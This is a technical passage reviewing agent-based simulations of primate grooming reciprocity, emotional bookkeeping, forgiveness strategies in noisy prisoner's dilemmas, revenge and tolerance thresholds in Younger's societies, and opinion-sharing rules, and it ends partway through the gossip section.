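Twenty agents live on a 300 by 300 metre square whose opposite edges join up. There is no food, so agents respond only to one another. A time step stands for one minute, a simulated day has 12 waking hours and a year has 350 days. Each agent has levels of arousal, anxiety and satisfaction. An attack, for example, makes its victim more anxious, and anxious agents groom more, which calms them.

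Each agent also holds two attitudes towards every other agent, FEAR and LIKE. FEAR is the other agent's rank minus the agent's own rank. Ranks run from 0.05 to 1 and never change, so FEAR is fixed. An agent seldom attacks those it fears and often moves away from them. LIKE runs from 0 to 1, starts at 0 and rises only when the other agent grooms it. Attacks do not lower LIKE, so agents hold no grudges.

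On its turn, an agent considers up to ten of the nearest agents it can see. The program gives each possible act towards each of them a probability and draws one act at random using those probabilities. A parameter called partner selectivity, which Evers and colleagues varied between 0 and 0.99, sets how strongly LIKE affects the chance of approaching or grooming someone. LIKE has no effect at 0, while at 0.99 an agent rarely grooms anyone it doesn't already like.

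While agent B grooms agent A, A's satisfaction with B rises by 0.1 per minute. Afterwards it falls by 0.02 per minute, so it is gone within 50 minutes at most. LIKE makes the feeling last longer. If Δt is the number of minutes since the last update and H is a constant called the history weight, then

new LIKE = (H × old LIKE + Δt × satisfaction) / (H + Δt),

unless the satisfaction is higher than this result, in which case LIKE jumps to the satisfaction level. A grooming session of six minutes, about the average in the model, therefore raises LIKE from 0 to 0.6 at once, whatever the history weight.

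This formula sets LIKE to either the current satisfaction or an average of the satisfaction and the old LIKE, so the new value can't exceed the larger of the two, and kindnesses don't add up. If B grooms A for six minutes today and another six tomorrow, A's LIKE for B returns to 0.6 and goes no higher. (Sessions less than half an hour apart build on each other, because some satisfaction remains from the first.) In Volkmer and Alsabah's model, by contrast, each friendly act adds 0.1 to whatever remains of the earlier ones. An EMO agent prefers a regular groomer to a newcomer only because LIKE has less time to fade between the regular groomer's visits.

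### A half-life that depends on the schedule

Evers and colleagues describe the history weight as the half-life of LIKE. Whether it is depends on how often the program applies the formula. When nobody has groomed the agent recently, satisfaction is 0 and the formula reduces to

new LIKE = old LIKE × H / (H + Δt).

With H = 180, a single update after 180 minutes multiplies LIKE by 180/360, which halves it. If the program updates every minute instead, it multiplies LIKE by 180/181 each time, which leaves about 37% after 180 minutes.

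The EMO-model updates every agent's attitudes whenever any of the 20 agents takes a turn. A resting or grooming agent takes a turn about every seven and a half minutes and a walking one every three seconds, so even if nobody walked, updates would come about 22 seconds apart. At that pace LIKE shrinks almost exactly as e^(−t/H), with a half-life of 0.69 × H. In their 2014 paper, Evers and colleagues say that updates are usually a few minutes apart and that a LIKE of 0.8 falls to 0.4 in a day when H = 720. By the printed formula, updates every five minutes would reduce it to 0.30 in that time. The half-life and the 0.30 are calculated from the printed formula, and checking whether the program applies it as printed would require its code.

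The table gives the half-lives that Evers and colleagues state and those that result from frequent updates. The last two columns show what remains of a LIKE of 0.6 if the groomer doesn't return. All days have 12 hours.

| History weight (minutes) | Stated half-life | Half-life with frequent updates | LIKE after a day | LIKE after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none (gone in 30 minutes) | 0 | 0 |
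| 180 | 3 hours | 2.1 hours | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 720 | 1 day | 8.3 hours | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 5,400 | 1 week | 5.2 days | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 21,600 | 1 month | 20.8 days | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The discrepancy hardly affects comparisons within the EMO-model, because it shortens all the half-lives by the same proportion. But it has a large effect in a program that copies the formula and updates a relationship only when two agents meet. With H = 720, a pair that spends a week apart would keep 12.5% of its LIKE after one large update and 0.1% after many small ones. Agents in that program would stay friends much longer, even with the same history weight.

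A modeller can find this kind of error by comparing the result of applying a decay rule in one long step with the result of applying it in many short steps over the same interval. The results should match, and will if the program calculates w = 2^(−Δt/h), where h is the intended half-life, and sets the new LIKE to w × old LIKE + (1 − w) × satisfaction.

### Why a medium memory works best

Evers, de Vries and colleagues (2016), in *Intermediate-term emotional bookkeeping is necessary for long-term reciprocal grooming partner preferences*, ran the model ten times for each combination of the five history weights in the table and five levels of partner selectivity (0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99). They recorded two simulated years per run and counted B as a preferred partner of A in any month when B received more than 10% of the grooming A gave.

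With a history weight of 0, an agent likes its groomer for less than an hour. If agents are also very selective, they seldom find anyone they like enough to groom, and grooming becomes rare throughout the group. With a history weight of 21,600, an agent likes its groomer for weeks. Agents end up liking almost everyone about equally, so even very selective ones have little reason to choose one partner over another.

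A medium-length memory separates friends from acquaintances. At a history weight of 720, an agent's LIKE for a partner that grooms it for six minutes every day is still about 0.22 just before the next session, while its LIKE for one that groomed it a week ago is almost zero. A selective agent then grooms the first partner and neglects the second. Being groomed makes the first partner like the agent more, so it is more likely to groom the agent again. The half-life must therefore be long enough for LIKE to persist between meetings with a friend, but short enough for it to fade between meetings with an acquaintance.

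Preferences lasted longest at a history weight of 720 and a selectivity of 0.99. An agent remained another's preferred partner for 2.25 consecutive months on average, against 1.25 to 1.7 months in most other settings. Many pairs close in rank stayed together for about four months, and one preference lasted the full two years. Preferences were also mutual at a selectivity of 0.99 with a history weight of 180 or 720, where Evers and colleagues found a correlation of over 0.875 between how long A preferred B and how long B preferred A. When LIKE had no influence on choice, the correlation was about 0.2.

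An outside observer could also infer the agents' feelings best in this setting. The correlation between how much an agent liked each of the others and how much it groomed them reached 0.95. At a selectivity of 0, the correlation was weak and negative. Agents groomed mostly up the hierarchy in that case, so high-ranking agents came to like their low-ranking groomers but seldom groomed them back.

An average of 2.25 months is a modest success. Evers and colleagues count in whole months, so the shortest possible preference is one month, and the best setting's average is less than a month longer than most of the others. They acknowledge that relationships of a year or more were very rare, whereas bonds in real baboons and chimpanzees can last several years, and that emotional bookkeeping may need to be combined with other mechanisms. They suggest that grooming from an established friend should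 perhaps raise LIKE more than grooming from others. In wild chimpanzees, grooming releases oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, only when it is with a regular partner. Evers and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of friends an agent can have.

The best history weight is uncertain as well. The tested values jump from 180 to 720 and then to 5,400, so the optimum could lie well above or below 720. The best selectivity was the highest one tested.

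A longer memory isn't always a disadvantage. The EMO team describes a 2014 model by Campennì and Schino that has no space. At each step, one of 50 agents chooses among 2, 10, 25 or 49 randomly drawn candidates and helps the one that has helped it most, as far back as it remembers. The more steps agents remembered, up to 1,000, the more help they exchanged in pairs. Evers and colleagues attribute the contrast with EMO to the choice rule. Campennì and Schino's agents act on the smallest difference between two candidates, so a longer record only makes the ranking more accurate. EMO agents choose by probability, and a small difference in LIKE barely changes the odds. It probably also matters that LIKE doesn't add up kindnesses, since a count of grooming sessions would still distinguish a frequent groomer from an occasional one when the memory of neither had faded.

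### A control without memory

An earlier experiment tested whether agents need to remember grooming at all. Evers, de Vries and colleagues (2015), in *Emotional Bookkeeping and High Partner Selectivity Are Necessary for the Emergence*, replaced the changing LIKE with a fixed one that depended only on the gap in rank:

LIKE = 0.243 − 0.36 × rank gap, or 0 if this is negative.

Agents next to each other in the hierarchy have a gap of 0.05 and a LIKE of 0.225 for each other. Those 14 or more places apart have a LIKE of 0. The two numbers give the group roughly the same spread of LIKE as emotional bookkeeping does.

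Most patterns persisted after the change. Agents in both versions groomed partners of similar rank and received grooming in return. The control agents already did this at a selectivity of 0.5, but agents with emotional bookkeeping needed 0.99 because they had to keep renewing their preferences. Reciprocal grooming in a simulation is therefore not evidence that its agents remember anything.

In the version with fixed attitudes, all pairs with the same rank gap groomed at similar rates. With emotional bookkeeping and high selectivity, some of these pairs became close and others ignored each other, depending on who had happened to groom whom. LIKE predicted grooming better than the rank gap did at a selectivity of 0.95 or more, and slightly worse at 0.5 or less.

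Evers and colleagues conclude that partner-specific bonds require emotional bookkeeping, but their control could hardly have produced such bonds, because it gives every pair with the same rank gap the same liking. A control with a fixed liking drawn at random for each pair would presumably produce them without any memory, and kinship might do the same in real monkeys. The experiment rules out rank as the source of these bonds, but not every other fixed preference.

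Agents that liked each other also fought more, because agents can attack only within one metre and friends spend more time that close. At high selectivity, LIKE predicted attacks better than the rank gap did, although it has no direct effect on the decision to attack. Real primates with close relationships, such as kin, also groom and fight each other often.

### Returning favours without remembering them

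Other modellers doubt that monkeys need any record of grooming. In *Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates, a Model*, Puga-Gonzalez, Hildenbrandt and Hemelrijk (2009) built GrooFiWorld, a simulation of 12 agents that stay in a group and store nothing about who groomed them. When one agent comes close to another, it estimates whether it would win a fight. Each estimate is favourable with a probability equal to the agent's own dominance value divided by the sum of both agents' values, and the agent attacks only after two favourable estimates in a row. Otherwise it considers grooming, which is more likely the more anxious it is. Fights raise the winner's dominance, lower the loser's, and make the loser flee.

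Suppose one agent is three times as dominant as another. It attacks in 0.75² = 56% of their encounters and considers grooming in the other 44%. The weaker agent attacks in only 6% and considers grooming in 94%, so most of the grooming goes up the hierarchy. Two equally dominant agents each consider grooming in 75% of encounters, so grooming goes both ways. Because losers flee, dominant agents end up in the middle of the group and subordinates at the edge. Agents therefore mostly meet others near them in rank, which makes grooming more mutual across the group.

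Puga-Gonzalez and colleagues measured reciprocity as the correlation between grooming given and grooming received. It was 0.31 when aggression was fierce and 0.45 when it was mild. When they removed space and let agents meet at random, the correlation fell to −0.52 and 0.00, respectively. When they removed the fear of losing, so that an agent was equally likely to consider fighting or grooming, it rose to 0.69 and 0.67. In this model, then, proximity made grooming more reciprocal and fear made it less so.

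GrooFiWorld also produced something resembling reconciliation. Former opponents groomed each other sooner after a fight than at comparable times without one, although no agent remembered the fight. A fight makes both opponents more anxious, and anxious agents groom whoever is nearby. The pattern appeared before Puga-Gonzalez and colleagues adjusted the model to match how often real macaques reconcile, and it almost disappeared when agents met at random.

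*Friendship, reciprocation, and interchange in an individual-based model* (Hemelrijk, Puga-Gonzalez and Hoscheid, 2015) describes a version of this world with friends, called FriendsWorld. An agent's friends are the 25% of partners it grooms with most, and it tends to follow them. Reciprocity became stronger, even though agents don't set out to return favours. According to the 2016 EMO paper, this happened only when aggression was fierce.

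Researchers disagree about whether "follow-your-friends" counts as emotional bookkeeping. Hemelrijk and colleagues treat it as a separate mechanism and offer predictions to tell the two apart, while Puga-Gonzalez, in a later paper with different co-authors, calls them similar. The EMO team objects that an animal would need to keep a total for every partner over the whole run to identify the top 25%, which may be more demanding than keeping one fading feeling.

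Puga-Gonzalez and Sueur (2017) kept friendship but removed space in *Friendships and Social Networks in an Individual-Based Model of Primate Social Behaviour*. In their model, Reaper, the chance of choosing a partner is proportional to the number of past grooming sessions with that partner, raised to the power 1.2. A partner with 20 sessions is therefore 2.3 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10. Friendships promoted cooperation but did not produce other patterns typical of macaques.

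### Explicit score-keeping

The most demanding explanation, calculated reciprocity, is that an animal remembers what it has given to and received from each partner, and pays back the difference. Researchers now mostly consider this implausible because an animal would have to remember so much over long periods, and the errors people make in recalling partners' behaviour support their doubts. Evers and colleagues add that the EMO-model produces reciprocal grooming without score-keeping, so monkeys would not need it. This argument from simplicity doesn't show that monkeys never keep score. None of the models above includes an agent that keeps score, so this table's entries for score-keeping follow from the definition of score-keeping.

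| | Proximity and rank | Emotional bookkeeping | Score-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a partner | None of past grooming | One fading feeling | Favours given and received |
| When an animal returns grooming | When the two happen to be close | Over a long period, without matching each favour | Soon after it notices a debt |
| Pairs with the same rank gap | Groom at similar rates | Differ widely | Can differ widely |
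| If animals met at random | Reciprocity disappears | Reciprocity remains | Reciprocity remains |

### Evidence from real monkeys

The timing of exchanges is evidence against prompt repayment. Female macaques balance grooming with preferred partners over longer periods, and in chimpanzees grooming over a long period predicts reciprocity better than grooming over a short one. Among male macaques, friendly contact predicted who would support whom in fights several weeks later, even after researchers controlled for contact at the time of the fights. The grooming results also fit the proximity explanation, because two animals that live side by side for months would balance their grooming over time without remembering it.

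Differences in how sociable pairs are suggest that personal bonds matter. Evers and colleagues cite a study of 1,212 pairs of female baboons in which differences in rank and age each explained only about 2% of the variation in sociability. In separate comparisons, relatedness through the mother explained 22% and relatedness through both parents 31%, so roughly 70% remained unexplained even by kinship. Some of that could be friendship, but it also includes measurement error and other unmeasured factors.

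Field researchers usually still find reciprocity after statistically controlling for proximity, and many took this as evidence against the proximity explanation. But when GrooFiWorld's creators applied the same test to their simulation, where proximity is known to be the cause, reciprocity remained there too. A better test is to control distance physically. In experiments that did this, primates who could provide benefits to others favoured close associates over random group members. This suggests that they have feelings about particular partners, but it doesn't show how long those feelings last.

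In *Mechanisms of reciprocity and diversity in social networks* (2018), Puga-Gonzalez, Ostner and colleagues compared GrooFiWorld, FriendsWorld and Reaper with grooming records from 14 groups of eight macaque species. They matched each simulated group to a real one in size, sex ratio and density of grooming links, and adjusted the intensity of aggression to improve the fit. They also ran a null model in which agents met at random and groomed or fought with equal probability.

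All three models produced reciprocity in every simulated group, while the null model never did, so reciprocity could not be used to tell the three apart. Real macaques reciprocated in 12 of the 14 groups, and none of the three models reproduced the two exceptions, both of which were Tonkean macaques.

The comparison of 11 network measures in the eight wild groups was also inconclusive. Reaper fitted best on five, and FriendsWorld and GrooFiWorld on three each. Some measures hardly distinguished between the models. Even the null model explained 97% of the variation in how closely connected individuals were, because it shared the real groups' size and density. Modularity, the degree to which a network splits into subgroups, distinguished between the models better. GrooFiWorld explained 34% of its variation and Reaper none, which suggests that subgroups depend on where animals are as well as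 whom they like. All the models with grooming rules made individuals' neighbours too interconnected, and Puga-Gonzalez and colleagues infer that real macaques choose their partners more selectively.

They did not include the EMO-model, and past grooming doesn't fade in either FriendsWorld or Reaper, so their comparison doesn't test the claim that friendship needs a medium memory. Evers and colleagues propose observing grooming between animals that have only recently begun to associate, since the course of a new relationship would show how quickly each animal's liking grows and fades.

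## Setting when agents retaliate

Agents in the EMO-model hold no grudges, so they never take revenge. A modeller who wants to include revenge has to decide which remembered injuries an agent retaliates for. Retaliating for all of them works badly once agents make mistakes, and if agents retaliate by killing, it can wipe out the population.

### The echo of one mistake

Suppose agents A and B both play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and A defects once by accident. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They keep swapping roles each round until another accident. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. The next accident may restore cooperation, but if the agent whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both go on defecting.

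After many accidents, all four combinations of moves become equally common, and the average payoff falls to (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, the same as for two agents that choose moves by coin toss. As with forgetting, the error rate affects only how soon this happens. If 1% of moves go wrong, the expected payoff is 2.58 in round 50 and 2.38 in round 100. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even arbitrarily low noise levels drastically worsen tit-for-tat's performance.

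Agents that move in turn do slightly worse. Neill (2001) points out in *Optimality Under Noise* that one accidental defection then leads to lasting mutual defection, because each agent copies the defection the other has just made. At low error rates the pair spends about half its time cooperating and half defecting, for an average payoff close to 2.

The order of moves also determines which alternatives to tit-for-tat recover from an error. Pavlov cooperates only if both agents made the same move last time. Two Pavlov players that move simultaneously cooperate again two rounds after an error, but if they take turns, they get stuck in a cycle of six turns. Firm But Fair, which defects only after its own cooperation was met with defection, recovers when agents take turns but not when they move simultaneously. Results from simultaneous play are therefore unreliable for models in which agents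 act one after another.

### Forgiving, apologising and waiting

Generous tit-for-tat ends the echo by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Call the probability of this g. A partner that defects once against such an agent and then cooperates again gains 2 in the first round, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round it gets 0 instead of 3 if the agent retaliates, an expected loss of 3(1 − g). Defecting once doesn't pay as long as

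2 ≤ 3(1 − g), or g ≤ 1/3.

A partner that always defects gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g. This exceeds 3 only if g is above 1/2, so 1/3 is the stricter limit. The evolutionary game theory library egttools uses the general formula, the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), where T, R, P and S are the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, the formula gives 0.8, so a modeller who changes the payoffs should recalculate g.

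When an agent forgives a third of defections, one mistake sets off two retaliations on average before the pair cooperates again.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, the offender instead accepts its punishment. An agent that defected by mistake keeps cooperating when its partner retaliates, and both then return to cooperation. This resembles the standing rule from indirect reciprocity, applied to a single pair. Contrite tit-for-tat works only if the agent knows that it made a mistake. If A cooperates and B misperceives this as a defection, A sees B's retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn.

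According to *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016), tit-for-two-tats retaliates only when its partner has defected twice in a row. A single mistake therefore triggers no retaliation, but a partner can exploit the rule by defecting every other round. The table compares the four rules. The second column gives the average payoff when two agents with the same rule play each other and 1% of moves go wrong. The other two columns give an exploiter's payoff per round when there are no errors.

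| Rule | Two agents with this rule | Partner that defects every other round | Partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 2.97 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2.99 | 4 | 1 |

A partner that always cooperates earns 3, so only tit-for-two-tats makes exploitation worthwhile. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. According to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), the two tested these strategies against all 63 entries to Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% error rate, and the generous and contrite versions of tit-for-tat did well while Pavlov did poorly.

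How much forgiveness evolves depends on the model. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) repeated a 1992 experiment by Nowak and Sigmund with 121 strategies that differed in how often they cooperated after a cooperation and after a defection. Strategies that nearly always defected spread first. An error-prone tit-for-tat had all but eliminated them by generation 250, and was then replaced in turn by strategies that forgave 10%, 20% and finally 30% of defections. But the winning strategy had earlier shrunk to less than a trillionth of its original share. The calculation allows shares that small, but in a simulation with a few hundred agents that strategy would have died out.

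Grim also placed the strategies on a grid, where each cell played its neighbours and copied the most successful one. In the first runs, on a grid of 10,000 cells, the usual winner forgave only 10% of defections, because many strategies disappeared within a few generations. When Grim introduced strategies in ways that compensated for the small grid, the best strategy forgave two thirds of defections.

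Forgiveness can also fail. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that forgiveness is essential when agents take turns and make mistakes. But it also finds that exploiters benefit from forgiveness if cooperation isn't valuable enough, and that forgiveness does badly in a population that exploiters already dominate.

### When revenge kills

In these games, an injured player loses a few points and the pair keeps playing. Younger (2005), in *Violence and Revenge in Egalitarian Societies*, simulated a small society in which revenge always ends in a death. One hundred agents, half of them female, live on a 20 by 20 grid with five food sources. An agent's hunger rises by one unit per step, and the agent dies when its hunger reaches 200 units or its age reaches 4,000 steps. Agents mate, have offspring and belong to one of two groups. Each run lasts 40,000 steps, or ten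 maximum lifetimes, and Younger ran every setting 20 times.

Each agent has fixed levels of altruism, aggression and fighting ability between 0 and 1, but females' fighting ability is at most 0.1. An agent carrying food shares it with others on its square if its hunger divided by 200 is below its altruism. An agent without food steals if this ratio is above both its altruism and 1 minus its aggression. At a hunger of 150, for example, an agent without food steals if its altruism is below 0.75 and its aggression is above 0.25.

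A would-be thief that is both more aggressive and a better fighter than its victim gets the food without a fight, and one that is less aggressive and a worse fighter doesn't try. If the thief is more aggressive but a worse fighter, it dies. If it is less aggressive but a better fighter, it kills the victim. These four cases are equally likely for two agents with randomly drawn traits, so half of the encounters end in a death.

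Every agent keeps a running tally for every other agent, and the tally does not decay over time. Food received from that agent raises the tally, and food stolen by that agent lowers it by at most 100 units per theft. When one agent kills another, every member of the victim's group on the same square deducts 4,000 points from its tally for the killer. Agents that meet also average their tallies for third parties.

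With revenge switched on, an agent attacks anyone on its square for whom its tally is negative, even if it is unaggressive and likely to lose. The better fighter survives, and witnesses from the loser's group deduct 4,000 points from their tallies for the survivor, even if it was only defending itself. As with image scoring, the reason for the act doesn't matter, so justified killings also create new enemies.

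When agents could steal but not kill, the population lasted to the end in all 20 runs. It lasted in 45% of runs when thefts could be lethal, and in 35% when agents also took revenge. The last two results differ by only two runs, which is too few to show that revenge made the population less likely to last.

### How much to tolerate

Younger then let agents take revenge only if their tally had fallen below a tolerance threshold. In these runs agents did not attack females or members of their own family, but could attack others in their own group.

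| Tolerance threshold | Runs in which the population survived | Deaths from revenge | Deaths from hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 9% | 17% |
| −25 | 70% | 5% | 16% |
| −50 | 60% | 3% | 22% |
| −101 | 65% | 3% | 16% |
| −200 | 75% | 3% | 16% |
| −400 | 85% | 0.8% | 22% |
| −800 | 55% | 0.7% | 22% |
| −1,600 | 80% | 1% | 23% |
| −3,200 | 70% | 0.6% | 23% |
| −6,400 | 80% | 0% | 23% |
| −12,800 | 70% | 0% | 24% |
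| No revenge | 80% | 0% | 24% |

Survival rose from 35% to 70% with a tolerance of 25 points, a quarter of the largest possible theft, and reached 85% at −400. These rates are imprecise because each comes from only 20 runs. The usual 95% interval is 18% to 57% for the 35% rate and 48% to 85% for the 70% rate. The ten settings with some tolerance averaged 71%, and they vary about as much as ten samples of 20 runs would if the true rate were 71% in all of them, so the peak at −400 and the drop to 55% at −800 could both be chance. The table supports the conclusion that some tolerance is better than none, but it does not identify a best level.

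Deaths from revenge follow a clearer pattern, falling from 9% to 3% by −50, staying there until −200, and dropping below about 1% from −400 onwards. Younger explains this by the size of the offences. A thief loses at most 100 points for a single theft, and averaging with an agent that knows nothing of the theft halves the loss, so at −50 most thefts no longer provoke revenge. At −400 hardly any agent can steal enough to provoke it, which leaves only killings. Beyond −4,000 a single killing isn't enough either, and revenge stops.

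These percentages come only from runs in which the population survived, so they understate the share of deaths caused by revenge. In the 13 runs without tolerance that ended in extinction, revenge caused 17% of deaths. The average over all 20 runs is about 14%, compared with 9% in the runs that survived.

High tolerance also allowed rare outbreaks of revenge killing. In one run with a threshold of −3,200, revenge killed one agent in the first 28,000 steps and then 22 within 100 steps. A threshold this low prevents feuds over food because thefts cannot bring a tally down that far, but a single witnessed killing can. If a witness then kills the killer, new witnesses deduct 4,000 points for that death, and the chain continues. Younger observes that feuds still ended before everyone was dead, partly because many killings had no witnesses and nobody knew whom to blame.

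A modeller can therefore choose a threshold by deciding how many offences of each kind should provoke revenge and adding up the points. If memories fade exponentially, the threshold must be below zero, because an agent that attacks at any negative value will hold a grudge forever, however fast it forgets. With a threshold of −25, and tallies that faded at the rate of hostility in Volkmer and Alsabah's model, a victim would stop seeking revenge for a theft of 100 units after about 1,730 steps. A grudge over a killing would take 6,300 steps to fade that far, which is longer than any agent lives.

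### Exempting victims, running away and rewarding killers

Many real societies forbid violence against certain people, so Younger also tested exemptions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the population survived.

| Exempt from violence | Lethal theft only | Lethal theft and revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45% | 35% |
| Females | 85% | 40% |
| Own group | 65% | 30% |
| Own family | 30% | 10% |
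| Own group and females | 100% | 60% |
| Own family and females | 80% | 35% |
| Own family and group | 55% | 55% |
| All three | 90% | 90% |

Exempting females was nearly enough to save the population when agents did not take revenge. When they did, no single exemption made much difference, and survival reached 90% only when every agent except males of the other group was exempt. Younger concludes that how much of the population is exempt matters more than who is exempt.

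Younger also suggests that violence within families can help, because it removes thieves that others meet often. This is doubtful. The main evidence is that survival fell from 35% to 10% when agents spared only their families, a difference of five runs. When agents already spared their own group, sparing their families as well raised survival from 30% to 55%.

In another version, agents fled, moving one square away whenever they saw someone for whom their tally was negative. The population survived in 95% of runs instead of 35%, but deaths from hunger rose from 17% to 45%, and the share of agents that reached old age fell from 71% to 37%. Others avoided an agent that had stolen once when very hungry, so it could no longer share with them. The sum of all tallies, which Younger uses as a measure of social cohesion, fell from 310 to −267. Revenge still caused 14% of deaths, about the same as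 the average over all 20 runs without flight, so less revenge doesn't explain the higher survival. When agents fled only from those rated below −101, populations survived in 50% of runs.

In the last variation, witnesses added 4,000 points to their tally for a killer instead of deducting them, as in societies that admire violent men. Survival rose to 80%, as high as in the runs without revenge, and revenge deaths fell from 9% to 3% because only thefts provoked revenge. Most of the damage from revenge therefore came from the rule that everyone who sees a killing becomes the killer's enemy.

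Population size also affects survival. When Younger supplied food for 400 agents instead of 100, survival rose from 35% to 70%, even though revenge deaths rose from 9% to 15%. In a small population, a few deaths can leave too few mates. If a modeller uses population survival to measure the effects of revenge, the results will therefore partly reflect population size.

Tolerance had a different effect in an earlier model with a milder penalty. In *Reciprocity, Sanctions, and the Development of Mutual Obligation in Egalitarian Societies*, Younger (2005) let agents refuse to mate with anyone whose tally was too low, but not kill them. Agents inherited from their mothers whether they shared or stole. The population survived in 94% of 50 runs at zero tolerance, 50% at a threshold of −20, and 100% with unlimited tolerance. At zero tolerance, thieves found no mates and disappeared within two or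 three generations. At −20, thieves sometimes displaced the sharers and then stole so much from one another that nobody would mate. With unlimited tolerance, thieves came to make up most of the population and kept breeding, so survival alone is a poor measure of success in this model.

### Leaders and wars

A later version of the simulation adds villages with leaders, who order villagers to spend part of each day collecting food for a common store. In a single village with lethal theft and revenge, the population survived in 90% of runs without a leader. It survived in 65% to 75% of runs when the leader could claim a quarter of each villager's day, and in 15% to 40% when the leader could claim three quarters. Villagers with less time to feed themselves stole more, and the thefts led to revenge, which killed far more agents than the thefts did.

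With two villages, leaders can also start wars. Under one rule, a leader attacks if its village is the stronger, judged by the leader's aggression, the number of men and the food in store. The other rule pools personal grudges. A village attacks if the sum of its members' tallies for the other village is negative, however slightly, and it is at least half as strong as its opponent. A single witnessed killing takes 4,000 points off the sum.

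Both villages survived to the end in 30% of runs without war, but in none under either war rule. War caused only 4% to 6% of deaths, probably because it usually ended early with the destruction of one village. Killings between individuals were more common when wars began from grudges, but not when they began from strength. When leaders had to be twice as strong before attacking, war deaths fell from 3.9% to 2.4%, but individual revenge killings rose from 0.3% to 2.8%. With both war and violence inside villages, 10% of runs ended with anyone alive, compared with 75% with violence inside villages but no war, and 90% with war and violence only between villages.

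### Peace through fear

Memory of violence can also keep the peace. Patrzyk and Takáč (2017), in *Cooperation Via Intimidation*, simulated 50, 100 or 500 agents that differ in strength. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma and may then fight, while eight others watch. An agent defects if it feels stronger than its partner and cooperates if it feels weaker. The chance that it feels stronger is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.8d)),

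where d is its own strength minus the partner's perceived strength. The loser of a fight and everyone who saw it add the winner to a list of up to 50 agents they fear. In the strongest version, a feared agent seems stronger than it is by six standard deviations. Two equally strong agents that don't fear each other each feel stronger half the time and so both cooperate in only a quarter of their games. If they do fear each other, each feels stronger less than 1% of the time, and they both cooperate in 98% of games.

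With 50 agents and the strongest fear, both sides cooperated in 70% to 75% of games, compared with about 20% when fear had no effect. With 100 agents the figure was 48% to 49%, and with 500 it was 24%, because agents seldom met anyone they had seen fight. Passing on news of fights to 20 others instead of 5 made no noticeable difference.

Retaliators didn't bring about this peace. Patrzyk and Takáč let four strategies compete: never fight, fight those who defected, fight those who cooperated, and fight everyone. Agents that fought everyone won in small groups and made up 78% to 89% of the population when fear was strongest. Beating weak cooperators is an easy way to look tough, and agents that attacked only defectors missed out on it. In this model, cooperating means submitting, and no agent is generous or trusts another.

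In a second model, bystanders could join fights. Some, called rangers, sided against defectors, and others, called thugs, sided against cooperators. When rangers cooperated with everyone, thugs took over. When rangers defected against known defectors, they won in 65% of 120 runs with 50 or 100 agents, but thugs won every run with 500 agents. Once one side had a clear majority, it stayed dominant, so the outcome depended partly on chance early in the run.

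Younger's conclusion about violence is the opposite of Patrzyk and Takáč's, largely because agents in the two models respond differently to witnessing a fight. In Patrzyk and Takáč's model, witnesses become more likely to give way to the winner, whereas in Younger's, witnesses from the victim's group must attack the winner when they next meet it, even if they are sure to lose.

The models also differ in what happens to the loser of a fight. In Patrzyk and Takáč's model, the loser gives up 9 points of fitness and survives, intimidated, whereas in Younger's the loser dies, so it cannot learn caution or have children. Patrzyk and Takáč also replace each generation with one of the same size, so their population cannot die out however much its agents fight. They measure success by how often both agents cooperate, while Younger measures it mainly by whether any agents survive.

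Younger's flight experiment comes closest to combining the two, because agents keep away from those they remember badly instead of attacking them. Nearly all of those populations survived, but the agents shared less food and more of them starved. Younger's agents have no further dealings with an enemy they avoid, while the frightened agents in Patrzyk and Takáč's model must still play with whomever the program pairs them with.

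## Letting agents share opinions about others

When two of Younger's agents meet, they average their tallies for everyone else, so an agent may attack a thief that never robbed it. Such gossip lets agents learn about cheats without meeting them, but it can also spread one false report to the whole group. The effect of gossip depends largely on how a listener combines what it hears with its existing opinion.

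### Four rules and one example

Suppose agent A is about to deal with agent C, whom it rates +0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1. A's friend B, whom A rates +0.8, has had bad experiences with C and rates it −0.5. A dislikes agent D and rates it −0.5, while D rates C +0.6.

Averaging gives every opinion the same weight. If the three pool their views, each ends up at (0.2 − 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = +0.1. Modellers call this DeGroot averaging, after Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. It leads a group towards agreement, but it also dilutes what a few agents know. If one agent rates a thief −0.9 and eight others know nothing and count as 0, all nine end up at −0.1. If agents attack anyone they rate below zero, averaging increases the number willing to attack the thief from one to nine, but if they attack only below −0.3, it reduces that number to zero.

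Under the "distrust if either distrusts" rule, agents exchange flags instead of scores. If B has flagged C as a cheat, A flags C too after the exchange. D's good opinion of C doesn't change this, because agents copy only accusations.

A weighted mix sets A's new score to (1 − w) times its own score plus w times the speaker's. With w = 0.8, the weight in Volkmer and Alsabah's formula, A's final score depends mostly on the last speaker. A ends up at +0.41 if it talks to B and then D, and at −0.30 if it talks to D and then B. With w = 0.2, the results are +0.17 and +0.12, so the order hardly matters.

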